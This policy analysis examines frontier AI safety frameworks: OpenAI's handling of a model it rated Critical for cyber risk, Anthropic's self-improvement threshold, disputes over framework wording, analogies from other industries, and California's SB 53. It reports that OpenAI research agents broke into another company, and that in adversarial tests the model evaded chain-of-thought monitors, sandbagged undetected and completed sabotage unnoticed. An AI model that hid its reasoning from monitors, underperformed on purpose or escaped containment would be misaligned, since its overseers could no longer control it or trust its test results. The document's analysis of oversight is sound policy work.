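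OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the framework required this slowdown and that OpenAI might be the first frontier company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

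Two passages of OpenAI's framework bear on whether a partial pause was enough. One calls for a "halt" when a model reaches the Critical threshold. The other also covers models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach it, and requires "additional safeguards" during development without mentioning a halt. Until 1 September, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, so it could rely on the milder passage. That day, it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, so on this reading OpenAI never had to halt.

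On a stricter reading, the duty began once OpenAI had good reason to believe that Astra was Critical, and OpenAI fell short because it never fully stopped training. The wording allows both readings, and OpenAI controlled when the finding was made.

OpenAI had not publicly specified the required safeguards beforehand, a gap that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described in 2025. OpenAI later concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the phrase the framework uses for models at the lower High level. Outsiders could therefore check the trigger, but not the response, against an earlier text.

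### What the rule caused and what the break-in caused

The framework was only one of OpenAI's reasons for slowing down. OpenAI attributed its new precautions to two separate developments, the July break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra, and said that Astra had played no part in the break-in. Readers can use OpenAI's statements to match most of the measures to their causes.

| Measure | When | Likely cause |
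|---|---|---|
| Stop to research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the break-in | Break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release | After the break-in | Break-in |
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for GPT‑5.6 Sol and more capable models | Announced 18 August | Mainly the break-in |
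| Pause of Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | 7 August | Framework |
| Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools | 7 August | Framework |
| Encryption of Astra's saved versions; alignment tests that it must pass before internal use | Before release | Mainly the framework |
| Hold on the largest training run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Formal review of safeguards before release | By 1 September | Framework |

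The order of events supports this division. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes strict new controls on training and testing after the break-in, then further measures once it appeared that Astra might be Critical. Axios reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". He spoke a few days before OpenAI announced anything about Astra.

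Without a framework, the break-in would still have led OpenAI to slow down, but OpenAI might have treated Astra more like its other models. The framework led OpenAI to take extra precautions, based on test results, with a model that had not attacked anyone. This is the main advantage of setting a threshold in advance. The framework also gave OpenAI a public word for the danger, "Critical", whose meaning anyone could look up.

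OpenAI disputes part of this account. According to Axios, it told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the break-in. Both can be true, since a company may bring forward work it had already planned. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that nobody was monitoring the escaped model because the company had underestimated it. A framework that starts from a model's measured abilities offers little protection when the company misjudges them.

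The Astra episode also bears on whether one company can slow down alone. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested this was impossible without regulation. OpenAI slowed down alone for several weeks, and wrote that the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But this shows only that a company will accept a few weeks' delay under a published rule, at least when an embarrassing incident also gives it a reason to.

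### The release, and a model that OpenAI withheld

Two days before Astra's release, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned that the model's safeguards might flag and interrupt legitimate activity, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted some disruption to its customers, which counts in its favour.

The system card also disclosed a weakness in one of the safeguards. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT‑5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these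 were adversarial tests and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions overall.

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card's section on alignment to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. This qualifies one of the most reassuring test results, that Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI openly reported all of this, but without a published Critical standard, nobody outside the company could say whether a model with these weaknesses should have passed.

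CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". A company that withholds a finished model gives up revenue, so the decision is better evidence of restraint than the wording of any framework. It is weaker evidence for fixed public commitments, because OpenAI's published framework contains no such bar and the company must have relied partly on judgement or an internal standard. Supporters of learning routines could cite the decision to argue that a company can act well without a fixed external rule.

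### The rewrite and the disputed reorganisation

OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before a model reached the Critical level, but it did not, so it judged Astra under the old text. When it announced the rewrite on 18 August, it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would bring together its safeguards across training and deployment.

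By then it had no good option. If it had published a Critical standard in August, it would have done so after seeing Astra's test results, and outsiders would have suspected it of choosing a standard that Astra could pass. Keeping the old text left it with no standard that anyone could check. It could have avoided both problems only by writing the standard earlier, when it knew less about what such a model would be like. Karnofsky would say that a standard written then would probably have been a bad one. Even so, a rough early standard, with an explanation of each later change, would have been more useful to outsiders than no standard.

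OpenAI gave a more detailed account of its safeguards on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI divided its measures into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Models train without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, a mechanism stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. An auditor with access could test that 35-second limit. These details are more exact than anything in the 2025 framework's passage on Critical models, but OpenAI published them eleven weeks after Astra's release.

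It is also unclear who at OpenAI now does the work the framework describes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the break-in. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over its areas, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI called the change streamlining before a share offering.

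OpenAI denied the Financial Times story on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw the story. Both sides agree that each subject has its own leader, but they disagree about whether a team still exists. Constantin worried that no single team now has an overview of all these subjects.

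A fixed commitment covers only what its writers thought to include, and the public text doesn't help much here. OpenAI's framework assigns oversight to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company, so OpenAI could probably reorganize the specialists who report to the group without breaking a promise. That change might affect the quality of its assessments more than a new threshold would.

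### Anthropic's threshold and its share offering

Anthropic reached its AI research threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, under a policy that no longer promised a pause. Its clearest statement on the matter appeared in the prospectus for its share offering, which it revised twice in fifteen days. Zinner compared the three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
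- On 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had failed to notice such an acceleration in time in the past.
- On 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic added that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic announced the day before the offering that it had activated part of the RSP.

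Readers learned more from the prospectus than from the policy page. US law makes companies liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be frank in it. Readers could also compare dated versions and see from a deleted sentence that the company had changed its mind. Advocates of fixed public commitments want frameworks to provide the same incentive to be frank and the same record of changes.

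Reaching the threshold committed Anthropic to fairly little beyond the security research, record-keeping and model tests it had planned since version 3.0. It intends to use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also wants its internal testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrow cases, but otherwise none of these plans requires it to slow down.

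Even these plans may have been unfinished. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic used the Roadmap that accompanied version 3.0 to set 1 January 2027 as the date for world-class internal testing and for "moving towards" the full recording of its work. It thought automated research might arrive as soon as early 2027 and expected to have met most of its goals by then. The determination came seven weeks before the 1 January date. Anthropic based the determination on future models, so it may still have the safeguards ready when those models arrive.

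OpenAI had promised to halt, so it had to explain how its conduct was consistent with that promise. Anthropic would have faced the same question under version 2.2 of its policy, and it might have responded by actually pausing, by offering a strained interpretation of the policy, or by openly dropping the commitment. But it had already openly dropped the commitment in February, so critics had no promise to cite against it in November.

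On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning Anthropic for pursuing recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI that can build itself. According to Techkoll, the signatories included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. They also wanted limits on Anthropic's political influence. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while, by his account, telling potential investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage.

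The threshold is fairly exact, but outsiders still can't check the finding. Anthropic had estimated in an August report that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, according to Zinner, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. The November determination depended on forecasts, and Anthropic had redacted its forecasts for future models. A precise rule makes a breach easier to establish only if outsiders can also see the evidence.

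Anthropic's experience also suggests that the consequences of abandoning a promise can be modest, since the company was selling shares to the public nine months after it dropped its promise to pause.

### Disputes over wording that nobody could settle

Gallagher describes three earlier disputes in which a company and its critics read the same published text differently. In the simplest, xAI published a framework in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher thought the danger of losing control was, if anything, greater with a model that acts on its own.

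Because the rule set a number, everyone could see the gap, and the two sides could argue only about which models the rule covered. The rule still did not stop the release. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. That release complied with the rule, but it is not reassuring that the rule allows a model that lies almost half the time.

Google's case depended on the meaning of "material". Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing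 evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to Gallagher that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous one. A score 2.7 times as high is a material change in the ordinary sense, though abstract puzzles don't measure dangerous abilities directly. Google may well have done adequate tests, but outsiders couldn't verify that without published results.

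OpenAI's dispute was about when a safeguard requirement applied. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard for safeguards against misaligned models. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Mowshowitz and Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

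The framework's text favours OpenAI's critics. For a model at the High level, it lists safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, and sets no further condition. Long-range autonomy appears in the neighbouring column, which explains that "in conjunction with" that ability, a model that could get around OpenAI's safeguards might undermine its control of every other risk. OpenAI could argue that a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need the safeguards, because the danger that justifies them is absent. But it also said that it had no robust way to test for that ability, so its reading made the requirement depend on something it could not reliably measure.

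Five months later, OpenAI agents broke into another company through a long series of actions that nobody had directed. The stricter reading might not have prevented this, since a security test may not count as large-scale internal deployment, but it would have pushed OpenAI to protect itself against its own models earlier. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them to its research.

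No independent body could decide any of these disputes before the models reached the public. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to correct any violation it confirms. But in a dispute over wording, the company would be judging its own interpretation of a text that it wrote and can amend.

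## What other fields show about publication and learning

The evidence from AI companies covers about three years and comes mostly from insiders defending a policy or critics attacking one. Central banks, hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants have had much longer to see how publication affects them. In two of these fields, economists measured what changed.

### Recorded debates at the Federal Reserve

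The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), made up of the Federal Reserve's seven governors and the presidents of its twelve regional banks, sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that no record from the tapes was kept. In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could assume that it would do the same with new ones. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

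Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared the four years before this discovery with the four years after. They counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also sorted what members said into 40 topics using a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They used each member's mix of topics to estimate how closely that member followed colleagues and how likely the member was to go along with Greenspan. They based the second estimate on an earlier researcher's reading of who had voiced disagreement.

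At the meetings, members first gave their views on the economy, which they had prepared over several weeks. They then discussed what to do about interest rates, usually in response to a proposal from Greenspan.

| Average change per member | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Statements | No clear change | −15.7% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29.4% |
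| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

Members spoke longer and cited more figures, but they questioned one another less in the policy discussion. Publication may not explain all of this. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed short interjections, and the economy was also changing.

Hansen and colleagues therefore looked at who changed most. A newcomer has more reputation to win or lose than a veteran, so publication should affect newcomers more. Their model was

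y<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + ηE<sub>it</sub> + φ(D<sub>t</sub> × E<sub>it</sub>) + ε<sub>it</sub>,

where y is some measure of how member i spoke at meeting t, E is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve system, and D is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. The term α<sub>i</sub> allows for lasting differences between members, δ<sub>t</sub> for anything that affected a whole meeting, and ε<sub>it</sub> for chance. The coefficient φ shows whether experience made a different difference once members knew about the transcripts. For numbers cited in the discussion of the economy, φ was −0.21. A newcomer's use of numbers therefore rose by 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 more than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. The average before 1993 was 8.3, so the effect was about half of the usual amount.

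Newcomers also brought a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy, which suggests that they prepared more. But they participated less in the policy discussion. Relative to veterans, their statements fell by 34% and their questions by 52%, they kept to fewer topics, and their estimated probability of not dissenting rose by 3.5%. The disclosure seems to have made people prepare more but speak less freely in the meeting.

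To find the net effect, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by how much other influential members later took up the same topics. Relative to veterans, newcomers' influence on the next meeting rose by between 0.8% and 5.5%, depending on the measure, and their influence on Greenspan rose by between 1.6% and 12.4%. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from preparation was probably larger than the loss from conformity.

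That conclusion is less secure than the two separate effects. A newcomer who conforms will tend to talk about whatever the committee discusses next time, and so may look influential without having persuaded anyone. A second version of the measure largely avoids this problem by comparing members' prepared remarks on the economy with the policy discussion later the same day. It shows a rise in influence of 1.8% to 6.7%, but little clear effect on Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues also reran the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, and found no significant rise in influence. The estimated increase for newcomers was about as large with the false date as with the real one, though too imprecise to distinguish from chance. They acknowledge that none of this shows that the committee set better interest rates.

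The transcripts also omit arguments that moved elsewhere. Calomiris (2020) argues that members negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. By his figures, governors cast 204 of the 373 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, but only 4 of the 76 between 1994 and 2013. Greenspan's dominance could account for part of the fall. Hansen and colleagues found mostly stronger effects when they left out the governors, who could easily talk to the chairman in private, so such talks don't explain their results. But the fall in governors' dissents may mean that they had stopped voicing their disagreements in the recorded meeting.

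The Bank of England's rate-setters now debate freely on one day and read prepared statements on another. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, after a delay of eight years. Hansen and colleagues thought this arrangement kept most of the benefit of publication and avoided most of the harm.

### Published death rates for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November of that year. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons often know things about a patient that no database records. A surgeon who worried about their published rate could therefore improve it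 by avoiding the riskiest patients.

A hospital can lower its published death rate by turning away sicker patients, even if more people die as a result. Suppose it operates on 100 healthier patients, of whom 2 die, and 100 sicker ones, of whom 10 die. Its death rate is 12 in 200, or 6%. If it turns away 50 of the sicker patients, it will report 7 deaths in 150 operations, or 4.7%. But if one in five of the patients it turns away dies without surgery, total deaths rise from 12 to 17.

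Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this pattern in the records of elderly Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. Their main innovation was to follow everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, about 1.8 million people, as well as those who had bypass surgery. They did this because hospitals have little control over who has a heart attack, whereas surgeons can choose whom to operate on.

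Dranove and colleagues measured illness by the hospital care each patient had needed in the previous year. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to bypass patients elsewhere, but heart attack patients did not. In an earlier survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons admitted that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

More heart attack patients had bypass surgery after the report cards, but all of the increase was among healthier patients, who gained little from it. Sicker patients became less likely to have angioplasty, a less invasive way of opening arteries. Their chance of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by over two percentage points (the usual rate was 9.4%), and their chance of another heart attack rose by about half a point. Whether more of them died depends on which date is used for when the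 New York report cards took effect. Hospital spending also rose.

Among bypass patients, the death rate fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, and earlier studies had credited the report cards with improving care. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that result but attributed it to the change in who had surgery.

The report cards also made severely ill patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. The study covers at most four years, which is too short for bad surgeons to leave or for hospitals to invest in better ones, and only two states adopted the policy. Dranove and colleagues didn't conclude that report cards are always harmful. They suggested publishing results for everyone with an illness, not just those who have an operation, because that would make it harder for hospitals to choose whom to count.

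Keeping surgeons' scores private might avoid patient selection, but it might also remove the pressure to improve. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post on this research, concluded that report cards change quality and patient selection only when they are public.

### Near misses without names

Aviation has a third approach: publish what happened and conceal who was involved. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and barely missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Connell notes in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that no other airline had heard about the first incident.

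The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded in May 1975 with a scheme for reporting such near misses. It promised not to discipline most people who reported promptly. According to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, the scheme received no reports in six months. Despite the promise, pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could take away their licences.

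The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an account of the system's first quarter, records 1,464 reports and 130 alerts to the FAA and others, who responded to 108 of the alerts. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023.

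Analysts read each report and may call the author with questions. They then remove all names, return the part of the form that identifies the author, and destroy the original. Selected reports go into a public database, where "ZZZ" replaces the name of any airport that might identify someone.

William Reynard, who directed the system, described two protections in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. One stops the FAA from using a report as evidence against anyone. The other spares the person who filed the report a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. It applies only if the violation was accidental, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA had found no violation by the same person in the previous five years. Reynard thought such a system could survive without the second protection but not without the first. Neither covers reports of crimes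 or accidents, which go to the Justice Department or the accident investigators with the names attached.

About 42% of reports involve no violation, so pilots don't use the system only to protect themselves. They are also frank, as Reynard found admissions of human error in over 70% of the first 297,000 reports. One result of the reporting was clearer wording for the kind of instruction that had misled the TWA crew.

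Nobody has measured how many accidents the system prevented, and there is no similar country without such a system to compare against. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports need not mean a rise in danger. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns against drawing statistics from the number of reports for this reason. The system finds hazards well, but NASA can't make anyone fix them, so it depends on a regulator and airlines that will act on what it finds.

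The ASRS also depends on a fixed public rule. The FAA had promised not to use the reports to punish pilots, and in 1979 it wrote that promise into its regulations, where every pilot could read it and the agency could not quietly drop it. In Schelling's terms, the regulator committed itself by giving up some of its freedom to punish, and this made it possible to learn from confidential reports.

### Ratings that only rivals see

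American nuclear utilities created an even less public system. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO's inspectors, some of them on loan from other utilities, spend about two weeks at a plant and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, but its president showed them to the utilities' chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues who knew its rating.

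Rees thought this embarrassment was powerful but showed that it had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees compared the regulator to a "gorilla in the closet", which INPO could threaten to let out. The industry's mutual insurer also gave utilities a reason to listen by requiring them to belong to INPO and taking its ratings into account when setting premiums.

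This seems to conflict with the finding that unpublished report cards had no effect on surgeons. INPO's ratings probably differed because they reached people who could act on them: other chief executives, the insurer and, if necessary, the regulator. When only the person or company being rated sees a score, nobody else can use it to press for improvement.

US plants became much more reliable during the 1980s, but INPO can't be credited with all of the improvement, since the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Rees's book is also a case study without a comparison group. Residents near a poorly rated plant had no way to learn of the rating. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly so that INPO would keep providing them.

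### Safety documents that protect nobody

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the danger had existed for decades and that the best chance to discover it had come shortly before the crash.

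That chance was the aircraft's safety case, a document that sets out the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team and QinetiQ accepted the work without adequate checks. Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

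In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that promise control over a disaster that nobody knows how to control. His examples include plans for civil defence in a nuclear war and for cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska. The oil spill plans failed when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. The planners had little relevant experience, so they reasoned from events that looked similar, such as small spills. Clarke didn't think they were necessarily lying. An organisation can come to believe its own plan, which then reassures its managers as well as the public.

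The Nimrod case stretches Clarke's term a little, because engineers did know how to find and fix a fire hazard. Karnofsky describes how public promises put pressure on findings, but BAE started from its conclusion even though it did not write the safety case for the public or need it to impress voters or customers. Confidentiality lets people be honest, but it isn't enough to ensure that they are. The ASRS works partly because pilots volunteer what they have just experienced, while the Nimrod engineers were completing a task that their customer's rules required.

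### Four kinds of published matter

Asking whether publication helps an organisation to learn is too general, because these organisations published different things.

| What people publish | Main evidence | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of incidents | ASRS | Others can avoid the same mistake | People stop reporting if the details identify them |
| Performance scores | Surgical report cards | Users can choose, and providers have a reason to improve | Providers choose easier cases |
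| Deliberations | Federal Reserve | Members prepare better | Members question less and conform more |
| Rules | The FAA's promise on reports | People can rely on the rule | Organisations comply only on paper, as with the Nimrod |

The evidence is strongest for the middle two rows, because economists had comparison groups for both. It is weakest for rules, because no case here compares an organisation that published its rules with a similar one that didn't. That comparison would be the most relevant to frontier safety frameworks.

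Frontier AI companies publish several kinds of material together. Frameworks contain rules, and system cards contain mostly scores, with some incidents. Karnofsky observed that writing the ASL-3 safeguards report exposed weaknesses, which resembles the extra preparation at the Fed. However, he was describing a prepared document, so his observation does not imply that Anthropic should publish the arguments its staff had while writing it.

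### What carries over to AI companies

The report cards are the easiest case to apply to AI companies, which also choose what to count. A company can pick the tests, the version of the model and when to test it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking scored just within the company's limit on a test of lying, but a reader can't tell from the score whether xAI had made the model more honest or had only trained it to pass. As a counterpart to Dranove and colleagues' remedy, a company could report on every model above a certain size, including those it uses only internally, so that it couldn't improve its record by leaving out the difficult ones.

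The Fed's experience suggests publishing written reasons and keeping discussion private. For example, each member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could write a short opinion before a release, and the company could publish the opinions later. FOMC members began to prepare more even though nobody outside the Fed would read their words for five years. So a delay long enough to protect trade secrets might still have an effect, although many AI staff may care less than central bankers do about their reputation in five years.

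Anonymity will be harder for AI companies to copy. The ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, so any one pilot is hard to identify. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment would identify the company to anyone who follows the field. Removing names could still protect the employee who wrote the report, if enough colleagues knew the same facts. To protect the company, the recipient would have to restrict who could read the report, as INPO does.

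Companies would also need a reason to share. United told only its own pilots about the misleading instruction because it didn't have to tell anyone else, and an AI company that finds a new jailbreak can likewise fix its own products without telling other companies. A neutral recipient would help only if regulators committed not to use the reports, as the FAA did. The exceptions to that commitment matter as much as the commitment itself. If confidential reporting excluded accidents, as it does in aviation, the break-in at Hugging Face would have called for an open investigation, but a model's failed attempt to break out could have been reported confidentially.

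INPO's conditions are the hardest to reproduce. In the 1980s, most utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by showing one another their failures. AI companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and a rival could use a bad rating against them. They may also be less exposed to one another's failures than the utilities were. A disaster at one company could bring strict laws for all of them, but a smaller failure might just send its customers to a competitor.

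INPO was also backed by the NRC, which could close plants. Some new laws require AI companies to file certain information confidentially with regulators, but no AI regulator has the NRC's record of closing plants, and no mutual insurer sets AI companies' premiums by their safety ratings. The Frontier Model Forum could already collect ratings from its members. But without someone to turn to when a member refused to improve, it would have as little leverage as INPO had over Peach Bottom before the NRC closed the plant in March 1987.

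Fantasy documents are also likely in frontier AI. Nobody has experienced the catastrophes the frameworks describe, so companies must reason from lesser events, such as ordinary cyberattacks or jailbreaks by hobbyists. Staff under pressure to release a model may start by assuming it is safe anyway, as the Nimrod engineers did with their aircraft. Haddon-Cave exposed the flaws in the Nimrod safety case partly by counting the hazards BAE had left open. A reviewer could similarly count the dangers in one of OpenAI's Safeguards Reports that had no tested safeguard at release. If OpenAI published that number, people would treat it as a score, and staff could improve it by listing fewer dangers. The reviewer would therefore need to see the full list and be able to add to it.

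## What the law requires companies to publish and update

Until recently, no law required an AI company to publish a framework or to follow one it had published. California now requires the largest developers to do both, and New York will from January 2027. The European Union gives them strong reasons to write a framework and show it to a regulator. All three make a company's promises enforceable but let the company choose most of them and change them later.

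### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first such law in the United States. Its framework requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

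The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting and testing capability thresholds
- applying safeguards when a model may be dangerous
- reviewing the evidence before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased weights
- responding to serious incidents
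- making sure that staff carry out these processes
- managing risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight

The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company could apparently comply with lax thresholds, as long as it described them clearly and kept to them.

The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material". Because the 30 days run from the change, a company can operate under a weaker rule for weeks before outsiders hear of it. Kydland and Prescott suggested the reverse, with a delay before a new rule takes effect. The company also doesn't have to publish a marked comparison or keep its old versions available. Anthropic's own proposal for a transparency law would have required companies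 to retain every version for at least five years.

SB 53 also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they have followed their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, an exemption that a California Legislature analysis lists among the bill's amendments. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

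A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

A fine of this size does little if the company can amend the rule. Suppose a company suffers 20 units of reputational harm when outsiders establish that it broke a rule, a fine adds 1 unit, and amending the rule openly causes 8. If outsiders would establish 75% of breaches, the fine raises the expected harm of a breach from 15 to 15.75, still well above the 8 from amending the rule. The law could matter more by exposing breaches, since it protects employees responsible for managing serious risks when they report violations. If that protection raised the chance of establishing the breach of a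 vague rule from 15% to 35%, it would, together with the fine, raise the expected harm from 3 to 7.35.

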